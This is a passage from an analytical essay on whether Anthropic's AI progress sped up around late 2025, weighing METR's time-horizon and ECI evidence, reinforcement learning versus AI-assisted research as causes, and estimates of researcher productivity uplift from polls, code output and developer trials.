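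Recent data points are too uncertain to show whether progress has sped up. The newsletter Understanding AI attributes much of the impression that progress was speeding up in early 2026 to Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon of twelve hours was double that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But two months after a model with a six-hour horizon, a new model should reach about 8.5 hours if horizons double every four months, or about 7.3 hours if they double every seven. Both values lie well inside the wide confidence interval around the estimate for Opus 4.6. Todd notes that Opus 4.6 was slightly above trend at a 50% success rate and about on trend at 80%.

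These choices strongly affect forecasts. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain how the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts after METR's revision. The project forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so capable that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

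The new version of METR's measure was only one reason the forecasts changed. The forecasters also added new models and reassessed older ones. Kokotajlo, impressed by Opus 4.6, now thought that an Automated Coder would need a horizon of one year rather than three at an 80% success rate. With four-month doublings, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The update lists no such change for Lifland, yet his date moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's, so a different reading of the trend can apparently shift a forecast by more than a year.

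By August, the same forecasters wanted to rely less on the horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that disagreement over superexponential growth could lead to "vastly different predictions", and that it wasn't clear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added forecasts based on labour uplift in coding and on company revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which they found somewhat encouraging.

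The new measure had the same trend problem. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested that coding uplift had risen from 1.25 times to four times in seven months. The forecasters extrapolate the part above one, which had therefore grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But the later survey covered Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's long-term ECI trend. Correcting for this lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. In August, the three forecasters' median dates were still November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

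### When many teams analyse the same data

Researchers in other fields have measured how much analysis choices matter by giving one dataset to many teams. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) reports the results from 29 teams that tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Their estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players than for lighter-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to nearly three times the odds (2.93), with a median odds ratio of 1.31. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the differences.

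Brain imaging involves a longer chain of processing steps. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues gave 70 teams scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles. The teams answered nine yes-or-no questions about brain activity, and no two teams processed the data in the same way. On one question, 84% of teams answered yes, compared with about 6% on each of three others and between 21% and 37% on each of the remaining five. The teams' underlying statistical maps were much more similar than their answers, because small differences put teams on opposite sides of a threshold.

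In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues asked 73 teams to use the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams produced more than 1,200 statistical models. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, about a sixth were significantly positive, and the rest were indistinguishable from zero. The organisers coded more than a hundred decisions in the teams' work and measured the teams' expertise and prior beliefs, but these factors together explained less than 5% of the variance in the results.

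A newer finance study most closely resembles the dispute over AI, because it also concerned trends. In *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) gave 164 teams the same trading records from a European futures market and asked how several properties of the market had changed over the years. The teams' estimates varied considerably, though less among analyses that reviewers rated highly or that others could reproduce. The spread also narrowed after the teams received feedback.

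Critics have disputed what such experiments show. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the red-card data and attributed the differing results to an unclear question. Some teams had in effect asked whether darker-skinned players get more red cards, and others whether referees treat otherwise similar players differently. When Auspurg and Brüderl specified the question precisely, the results fell within a narrow range. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023) responded to the immigration study in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effects*, objecting that most of the estimates were close to zero. The teams disagreed much more about statistical significance than about the size of the effect.

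Both objections help in interpreting the estimates for Anthropic. Part of the gap between 1.4 and 1.9 may arise because one question was about the industry and the other about a single company. Stating the question exactly would remove that part. But the second objection is not very reassuring here, because although a range of 1.1 to 2.9 is a disagreement about size, the low and high ends have very different practical consequences.

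### Multiverse analysis

A single team can also examine its own choices, using a method that Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. The analyst lists all the reasonable options for every decision, runs the analysis under every workable combination and reports all the results. Readers can then see whether a conclusion holds generally or depends on one or two decisions.

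For the AECI, an analyst might consider four sets of models, two ways of dating them, three baselines, three trend shapes and five assumptions about task difficulty. These choices combine into 360 specifications, minus those that make no sense, such as using release dates for unreleased models. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, recommend sorting the estimates from lowest to highest and marking the choices that produced each one below it. If all the ratios below 1.3 shared one assumption about difficulty, readers would know which assumption to debate.

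METR reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9, which is more useful than a preferred figure alone because it shows how much the ratio varies with these choices. But the range doesn't show where most of the estimates lie or what happens when several choices change together. An analysis that covers all developers, includes a jump and uses a later baseline might give a ratio below 1.4, or the changes might partly cancel out.

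The share of specifications that produce a result is not the probability that the result is true. If 300 of the 360 ratios exceeded 1.5, the chance that Anthropic had sped up by more than 1.5 times would not be 83%, because the analyst could change that share by adding more variants of one option. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, warn that including inferior options, or options that answer a different question, makes results look more fragile than they are. They would include only equally good options. Most of the assumptions about difficulty fit METR's data about equally well, so they may qualify by that measure. A chart limited to public models is harder to defend as equally good, because it discards some of the best evidence against a single jump.

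A multiverse analysis also cannot reveal an error that all its specifications share. If Anthropic has increasingly trained its models on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, the recent scores are too high whichever models, dates or baseline the analyst picks, and all 360 ratios are probably too high as well.

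## Disputes over what caused the faster progress

If Anthropic's models really are improving about twice as fast as they did before late 2025, AI may be the reason, but several other things also seem to have changed at the company in the same period.

### The candidate causes

AI assistance lets researchers write code faster and run experiments they would once have skipped. Large-scale reinforcement learning gives models far more practice on problems whose answers a computer can check, so it could raise scores quickly even if people wrote all the code. Anthropic may also have hired more or better researchers, or given them more chips for experiments. If its progress before late 2025 was unusually slow, part of the apparent speed-up is a return to normal.

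An input that has always grown at the same rate is a poor explanation for faster progress. If a company has increased its research staff by 70% every year, its earlier rate of progress already reflects that growth. Cotra describes how steady growth in staff and compute used to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, which kept progress roughly constant. Hiring therefore explains an acceleration only if hiring itself sped up or the new people were unusually good. dprkay guesses that the number of capabilities researchers grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year, and adds that nobody can produce new experts quickly. Of the eleven Anthropic researchers METR quotes, two mention hiring, one calling it the biggest factor and the other placing it in the top two.

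Compute for experiments is easy to confuse with compute for training. A company uses training compute to train the model it intends to use or sell, and experiment compute to find out which methods to include in that training run. If Anthropic gave its researchers more chips for experiments, they would find better methods, even if training compute grew no faster than before. Anthropic could probably afford this, since Todd estimates that its revenue was growing tenfold a year.

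A slow baseline and late adoption of reinforcement learning may be the same explanation for the faster progress. If Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI, the delay would have made its progress in 2024 and 2025 look slow next to OpenAI's.

### METR's case for AI

METR first rules out faster growth in training compute, in a sentence that dprkay quotes. Presumably, METR reasons that if training compute tripled every year both before and after October 2025, it contributed about as much in each year, so the extra progress must have come from better methods or better data. METR saw Anthropic's compute figures, which are not public.

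METR's statement rules out less than it may seem to. Todd raised the possibility in the spring that Anthropic had made one unusually large increase in training compute for Mythos, bringing forward gains it would otherwise have made later. Mythos costs about five times as much to use as Opus, which suggests a much larger model. dprkay finds it hard not to see a jump at Mythos, but suggests this could be consistent with METR's statement if Mythos was on the long-run compute trend and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 fell below it. METR's statement also refers only to training, so it doesn't rule out faster growth in compute for experiments.

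METR concedes that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. The timing of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, supports this. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) recalls that it was the first model that usually got his everyday coding problems right. Before that, he had to correct Anthropic's coding agent so often that it didn't clearly save him time. Anthropic's staff had Opus 4.5 before the public did, but they had to build it with weaker tools. The model came out near the start of METR's faster period, so the kind of AI assistance Willison describes arrived too late to explain the first part of the acceleration.

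METR's reasons for the concession are harder to see. dprkay quotes an Anthropic researcher, identified only as L, whose "favored interpretation" is a non-AI factor. Anthropic redacted the factor, so readers don't know what it is. It could be reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suggests, or something no outsider has thought of.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. Cotra, who did not see the unredacted report, writes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this guess. Her own argument suggests one possible reason. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so sustaining the new pace takes ever more research effort. Human staff grows at about the old rate, but AI assistance grows with each new model and could supply the extra effort. This is a reason to credit AI only if no other input is growing fast enough to do the same.

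| METR's claim | How sure METR is | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration | Confident | The conclusion, without the compute figures |
| Other factors mattered a good deal in late 2025 | Thinks it likely | Model dates and staff remarks, one with the factor redacted |
| AI causes about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026 | A guess, "substantially uncertain" in Bot Mutiny's summary | Staff remarks; Anthropic redacted the main reasons |

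If Anthropic's pace has doubled and METR is right that AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.7 rather than 2, because Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI's multiple would be about 1.2 if the overall acceleration were only 1.3, and about 2.1 if it were 3. If AI accounted for just half of a doubling, its multiple would be about 1.3.

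### nostalgebraist's counter-argument

nostalgebraist builds a rival explanation from public scores:

1. The industry's best ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared.
2. That change came from OpenAI, whose models then led the industry for a while. Anthropic's own trend did not change in 2024.
3. Anthropic's trend steepened in late 2025, suddenly and also by a factor of about two.
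4. Nobody credits coding agents with the 2024 change, because they were not yet good enough.
5. The same advance, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, may therefore have reached Anthropic later than it reached OpenAI.

The evidence for a change in 2024 is good. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The date is less certain, since Epoch AI's estimate of April 2024 falls five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. Reasoning models could still be the cause, because a method that looks for a change in slope but doesn't allow for a jump could easily date the change too early. Suppose scores were rising by 6 points a year, jumped by 3.5 points in September, and then rose by 14 points a year. The new trend line, extended backwards, would meet the old one in April,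 although nothing changed until September.

Time horizons suggest a smaller effect. Epoch AI found that their growth accelerated by 40%. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically, which he judged to be around 50% faster. He added that large increases in reinforcement learning had not produced very large jumps. If reinforcement learning made progress 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast, the same advance arriving late at Anthropic would explain only about half of a doubling in the pace of progress.

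Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models begins with OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, which makes OpenAI's part in the 2024 change fairly clear. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead on 31 March 2025 with a score of 144.6, and OpenAI's o3 passed it two weeks later with 147.1. Google had therefore matched OpenAI within about half a year of the first reasoning models.

That makes Anthropic's delay harder to explain. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length before answering, in February 2025, about eight months before its trend steepened. The argument still holds if the effect depends on the scale of reinforcement learning and Anthropic kept its training small until the autumn. nostalgebraist does specify large-scale training, but there are no public figures on when Anthropic reached that scale.

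The similar size of the two changes is weaker evidence than it looks. Estimates of Anthropic's acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so many other changes would also appear similar in size. nostalgebraist also acknowledges that the public data for Anthropic are sparse and noisy.

An earlier Alignment Forum comment by Popst supports the point about coding agents. Popst notes that the ECI acceleration came at least 18 months before AI coding tools helped researchers, and doubts that the tools sped up anyone at an AI company before Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex were released in September 2025. Popst attributes the acceleration to companies scaling up methods that started from a very low level but are expensive to expand, which would make the acceleration temporary.

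For example, a company whose training compute triples every year might spend 2% of it on reinforcement learning in the first year, 20% in the second and 60% in the third. Its compute for reinforcement learning would grow thirtyfold and then ninefold. The next year it could grow at most fivefold, even if the company stopped all other training, and after that at most threefold a year. Total training compute would still only triple each year, so it would be true throughout to say that its growth hadn't sped up. METR could have noticed such a shift because it had separate compute figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning, but outsiders couldn't. Even so, dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning's share may now be too high to double again.

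Sceptics are often told that internal models show a lasting change of slope, and Mowshowitz uses those models to reject a single jump at Mythos. This does not answer nostalgebraist, because OpenAI's trend also stayed steeper after 2024, so a late arrival of the same training advance would be expected to produce the same lasting change.

METR agrees with much of nostalgebraist's argument, since it thinks that non-AI factors mattered a good deal in late 2025. They differ mainly about what has kept the pace high since then. On METR's account, AI largely replaced whatever caused the first acceleration. If the pace stayed level at twice the old rate all year, the earlier causes must have faded about as quickly as AI's contribution grew, which would be something of a coincidence, and one that nostalgebraist's account doesn't require. But if the pace rose during 2026, as dprkay guesses, AI could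 have added to the earlier causes instead of replacing them. The data are too sparse to show whether the pace stayed level or rose.

nostalgebraist's account also doesn't explain what became of all the extra work. Anthropic's researchers report trying far more ideas than they used to, and it would be odd if this had no effect on their models. The effect could be small if most of the additional experiments are ones that researchers had sensibly skipped before, or if scarce compute limits how much they learn. METR's fuller access to the evidence is also a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning is the whole explanation.

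### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind also uses AI heavily, but its October 2026 safety report on its new model, *Gemini 4 Argon*, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". "End-to-end" refers to the whole process of producing a better model, rather than single steps such as writing code. The report also found that AI is automating some parts of the research but that humans remain involved.

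Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, emphasized something different a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was speaking to the *Financial Times* and meant that AI helps researchers design, tune and debug its successors and generate data to train them. He did not claim that the process runs on its own, so he was using the term much more loosely than Anthropic does.

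The two accounts are compatible if AI helps a great deal without making progress faster. Suppose a company's models have always gained ten points a year. Because ideas have become harder to find, the gain would now be seven points without AI, but AI keeps it at ten. AI is then a major factor in the company's progress, even though progress hasn't accelerated. On this reading, Google DeepMind's October finding doesn't show that AI contributes little.

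The faster release schedule is weaker evidence than it seems. Faisal counts four Gemini 4 models released between 13 October and 18 November: Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. They differ in how they trade speed against depth, so a company could release all four without improving its best model more quickly. AI's contribution may have grown after Google DeepMind finished its October assessment, but five weeks of releases is not enough to establish a new trend.

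The October safety report on Argon found no significant acceleration, but in a November interview Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement for a run of releases that began with that model. The report is the better guide to the pace up to October because its finding covers the research process as a whole, while press accounts of the interview give no figure for AI's share.

### Causes that arrived together

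Fitting Anthropic's scores more carefully cannot settle the dispute, because several causes may have begun to act within a few months of one another. A hypothetical company's models might gain five points every half-year until it adopts a new training method, and then ten points in each of the next two half-years. The method may have added the extra five points both times, or it may have added five in the first half-year and only one in the second, when AI assistance added the other four. Both explanations match the scores exactly, and both would also fit another ten-point gain in the next half-year.

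The causes also strengthen one another. Reinforcement learning produces models that write better code, which then help researchers improve reinforcement learning. Better models also bring in revenue, which pays for staff and chips. Suppose that without large-scale reinforcement learning, Anthropic would have had neither the direct gains nor a useful coding agent, and would not have sped up at all. Suppose also that taking AI away from its researchers today would remove 80% of the acceleration. Someone could then correctly attribute all of the acceleration to reinforcement learning and 80% of it to AI, because the two figures measure the effects of different changes.

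Compute and better methods are just as hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its new model with three times last year's compute, and would have needed ten times last year's compute to match it with the old methods. The natural estimate of the new methods' contribution is ten divided by three, or a factor of about 3.3. But some methods work better in larger training runs, so the new ones might give only a factor of 2.5 with last year's compute. The rest of the gain requires both the new methods and the larger run. Davidson expects the difference to be small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months.

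Comparisons between companies help because the same causes did not reach all of them at the same time.

| Company | Reasoning models | Help from AI | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | From September 2024 | Coding agent reliable from November 2025, in Willison's experience | About twofold in 2024, with no second change that nostalgebraist can see |
| Anthropic | From February 2025; date of large-scale training unknown | Coding agent reliable from November 2025, in Willison's experience | About twofold from late 2025 |
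| Google DeepMind | Leading the ECI by March 2025 | Some parts of AI research becoming automated by October 2026 | None significant, by its own account |

OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, which is the closest thing to a test of reinforcement learning without AI assistance. November 2025 is closer to a test of coding agents, because Willison found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents both became reliably useful that month. If such tools were enough to double a company's pace, OpenAI should have sped up again. This is the best evidence for nostalgebraist's view. Google DeepMind's October finding also supports that view, since AI can evidently take over parts of a company's research without significantly speeding up the whole process.

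But Google's record may also be a problem for nostalgebraist. If Google DeepMind's pace has been steady since before its first reasoning models, then reinforcement learning did not noticeably speed it up either, and there is less reason to expect reinforcement learning to double Anthropic's pace.

Three companies are a small sample, and they are not independent, because they hire one another's researchers and learn from one another's models. METR's estimate for Anthropic includes unreleased models, while nostalgebraist judges OpenAI by its public ones, so a recent acceleration inside OpenAI might not be visible yet. OpenAI's internal ECI is a better comparison for Anthropic's index than OpenAI's public scores are.

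Anthropic may also have had better AI to work with. Its researchers were using Mythos while most outsiders still had Opus, and a model that can run experiments well might speed up research far more than one that mainly writes code. If this is why Anthropic alone sped up, its rivals should speed up too once they have models as good. But if Anthropic sped up because it was late to a training advance, its rivals have already had their speedup from that advance.

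## What a faster pace says about researchers' productivity

If AI accounts for most of the doubling in Anthropic's pace, the company's researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done, and they say they are. Brinsa reports that staff voted with emoji reactions in informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat app. On average, they said the most capable internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work in October 2026. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

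An average of votes can mislead even when everyone votes honestly. If nine people say that a model makes them three times faster and one says a hundred times, the average is almost thirteen, which is far from what any of them said. In late 2025, heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 at Anthropic reported speed-ups with a mean above 3x but a median of 2x. The emoji polls were also more casual than the staff survey that METR had criticized.

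The meaning of "faster" also matters. Kwa distinguishes serial uplift, in which AI helps as much as making every researcher do everything *X* times faster, from parallel uplift, in which it helps as much as having *X* times as many researchers. Serial uplift is worth more because ten people can try ten ideas at once, but they cannot finish ten steps in a tenth of the time if each step depends on the last. Someone who works ten times faster can do both. Cotra compares a tenfold serial uplift to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring any number of people.

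### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra arrives at a figure close to the polls by working backwards from METR's factor of two. The calculation treats capability as effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. When two growing quantities multiply, their exponential growth rates add:

*g*<sub>effective</sub> = *g*<sub>compute</sub> + *g*<sub>efficiency</sub>

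If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all the extra growth. Doubling the total then requires

new *g*<sub>efficiency</sub> / old *g*<sub>efficiency</sub> = 2 + *g*<sub>compute</sub> / old *g*<sub>efficiency</sub>

If a company's training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, its effective compute grows ninefold a year. At twice the pace, effective compute would grow ninefold every six months, or 81-fold a year. If compute still only triples each year, efficiency must grow 27-fold. That is three triplings a year instead of one, so the growth rate of efficiency must triple. If compute had been growing only half as fast as efficiency, the growth rate of efficiency would have to rise 2.5-fold.

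Cotra estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. The lower end is quite plausible. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in the tripling example, efficiency would grow at 1.4 times its old rate without AI and three times with it, so AI's contribution is a factor of about 2.1.

The next step is from algorithms to the people who improve them. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so their labour is only one input. Cotra combines the two with a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics:

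research progress = labour<sup>*w*</sup> × experiment compute<sup>1−*w*</sup>

The weight *w* represents how much labour matters. Cotra makes labour and experiment compute equally important, so *w* is one half and progress rises with the square root of labour. With the same chips, doubling progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Efficiency growth that is 2 to 3 times as fast therefore implies a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

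Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10, because several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company needs 2.5 times its old research progress, and its algorithms are already twice as efficient as they would have been at the old pace. If each doubling of efficiency makes further gains 25% harder to find, the company needs 2.5 × 1.25, or about 3.1 times the old research input. Squaring this gives a labour uplift of 9.8. If further gains became 50% harder instead, the required uplift would be about 14.

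The same calculation run forwards shows how "twice as fast" and "twelve times as productive" can both be true of one company. The square root of twelve is about 3.5, and dividing by 1.25 to account for harder ideas means efficiency grows 2.8 times as fast as before. If compute used to supply half of all progress and still grows at its old rate, the overall pace is the average of 2.8 and 1, or 1.9 times the old pace.

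### How sensitive the estimate is

Cotra finds that the estimate of ten matches the polls "surprisingly well", but calls it very uncertain. Different weights for labour produce very different answers. The table shows the labour uplift a company would need, without allowing for new ideas getting harder to find.

| Weight on labour | Efficiency growth doubles | Rises 2.5-fold | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
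| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4.0 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.4 | 5.7 | 9.9 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |

The answer is also sensitive to the overall pace, which METR put at 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. If the weights are equal, compute and efficiency grow equally, and AI accounts for all of the acceleration, the low end implies a labour uplift of 2.6 and the high end 25. Because this range is so wide, the match between ten and twelve only modestly supports either figure.

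If researchers had more compute for experiments, they would need less uplift. If Anthropic gave them 50% more compute than its old trend would have provided, the 6.3 in the middle of the table would fall to 4.2.

The Cobb–Douglas formula also assumes that enough labour can always make up for scarce compute. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and it is 1 in a Cobb–Douglas function. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labour could only double research progress. No amount of help from AI could then raise efficiency growth 2.5-fold, and Anthropic's doubled pace would need some other explanation, such as more compute for experiments. Cotra's calculation therefore shows how productive researchers would have to be if AI caused the speed-up, but it isn't evidence that AI caused it.

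### Working from code instead

In July 2026, Kwa derived a much smaller uplift from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per person. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps only with coding, and that coding and other work combine in a Cobb–Douglas function. Under these assumptions, the uplift is the square root of eight, or about 2.83.

The gain in researchers' productivity depends less than one might expect on how well coding can replace other research work, because the total amount of code reflects both how fast people write it and how much time they spend on it. If coding were a poor substitute, extra code would be of little use without more thinking to go with it. People would then shift their time to other work, and only an enormous speed-up in coding could produce eight times as much code. If coding were a good substitute, people would spend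 nearly all their time on it, and a much smaller speed-up would be enough.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up in coding | Time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes, thanks to a numerical coincidence. Let *M* be the increase in code, *β* the share of time that researchers used to spend coding, and *σ* the elasticity. Near *σ* = 1, the change in the logarithm of the uplift is approximately

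*β*(1 − *β*) × [−ln *M* + (ln *M*)²/2] × (*σ* − 1)

The expression in square brackets is zero when *M* equals *e*², or about 7.4, and only 0.08 when *M* is 8, so the elasticity happens to have little effect on the estimated uplift near these values. Raising the elasticity from 1 to 1.5 increases the estimate by about 1% when code output is eight times the old level, but by about 12% when it is sixteen times.

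The quality of the code is a more serious problem. AI probably helps most with low-stakes code, and allowing for this reduces Kwa's estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers with AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task. Applying a middle value of 1.83 to Anthropic's code reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08.

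Researchers also use AI to write things they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a web tool that shows how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa still thinks the uplift from coding agents is probably over two, and that 2.5 is a reasonable central estimate. Nate Rush, one of the colleagues who disagree, accepts that an uplift of two is plausible but objects to relying so much on one measure. Rush reckons that if AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and roughly half of it is nearly worthless, Anthropic is producing only about 2.5 times as much useful code. By Kwa's basic formula, that would be an uplift of about 1.6.

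Kwa and Cotra also relate productivity to progress differently. Kwa uses weights that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggested, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. With these weights, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research and development by a factor of 1.77, and doubling the speed requires an uplift of 3.52. Kwa compares the result directly with a doubling of Anthropic's overall pace. Cotra first adjusts for better algorithms being only one source of progress, and then for ideas becoming harder to find. With Greenblatt's weights and Cotra's first adjustment, doubling the pace requires an uplift of 5.3 to 7.4 rather than 3.52.

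Part of the gap between Kwa's 2.5 and Cotra's 10 probably comes from real growth, because Kwa used figures from the second quarter of 2026, while Cotra was writing about October, when staff had better models. Code per person at Anthropic had already risen from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second.

Code alone is unlikely to explain the rest. By Kwa's basic formula, a tenfold uplift from coding would require a hundredfold increase in useful code. If the increase were sixteenfold, AI would also have to make researchers about six times as productive at everything else, including choosing what to test and interpreting the results, which code counts barely measure. Kwa assumed no help with that work, but notes that even a 1.3-fold gain there would raise the July estimate from 2.83 to 3.22.

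### Trials of what developers report

METR's trials of software developers give some reason to distrust the polls. In the first, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, and the developers recorded how long each one took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

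They were therefore wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size. Coding agents have since improved so much that the slowdown no longer applies. The error in self-assessment may persist, although Kwa attributes part of it to inexperience with AI, which would not apply to Anthropic's staff.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who did more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the result a poor guide to the real effect.

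The main problem was that more developers now refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the trial tended to miss the people who expected the most from the tools. Among those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. For example, a developer might have eight tasks that each take ten hours without AI and nine with it, and two that each take twenty hours without AI and two with it. AI would save 37% of the time across all ten tasks, but if the developer submitted only the first eight, the trial would show a saving of 10%.

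Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so their time on each task was hard to record. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of the first trial's $150, probably discouraged some people too. METR believes the true speed-up is probably larger than the trial's estimate, but the data don't show how much larger. METR is considering paying more for shorter, more intensive experiments, so that developers are more willing to work without AI.

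Another way to check self-reports is to ask people about value as well as speed. In METR's May 2026 survey, which defined value as what respondents, their teams or their leadership would find valuable, the typical value multiple was about half to two thirds of the speed multiple. Cotra's tenfold uplift is an increase in the value of research work, while the Slack polls asked about speed. If the same discount applied at Anthropic, working twelve times faster would mean being about six to eight times as productive. That would still be a very large uplift, and Cotra's method allows for it, but it would no longer closely match the tenfold figure.

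### From more code to more software

Large studies of programmers have found that productivity gains from AI tools shrink between writing code and finishing a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where many programmers store and share their work. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when the tools were less widespread. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from code autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

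| Measure of output | After adopting AI, as a multiple of the old level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Lines of code can overstate gains in productivity. By Kwa's basic formula, 17.3 times as much code would mean an uplift of 4.2, but these developers released only 1.3 times as much software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks where people still have to review and combine the code. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. In a job with two equally important stages and this elasticity between them, making the first stage instantaneous would multiply output by about 1.26 if people spent as long as before on the second, or by about 2.5 if they also spent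 all the time they saved on it.

The gains shrink again once software reaches users. Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces and found more new apps in most of them, but no increase in the use of new apps in the first three months after release. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company, whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests and paid for unlimited use of AI tools. Ten months later, active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before the order.

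AI probably caused only part of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used coworkers' output in the same month to remove changes that affected everyone. They estimate a 1.46-fold gain from AI. This method may also remove some of AI's benefits, if those reached everyone at once. Output rose about threefold among the heaviest users and not at all among the lightest, but developers who were getting more done may have used AI more. Spending on the company's main AI coding tool rose twentyfold per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold.

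The typical pull request nearly doubled in length, so the developers did not meet the target by dividing their work into smaller pieces. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests to review but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and more of those reviews were approvals without a comment. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise, which suggests that quality did not decline, but He and colleagues did not measure how much the extra code achieved.

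### Why research may respond differently

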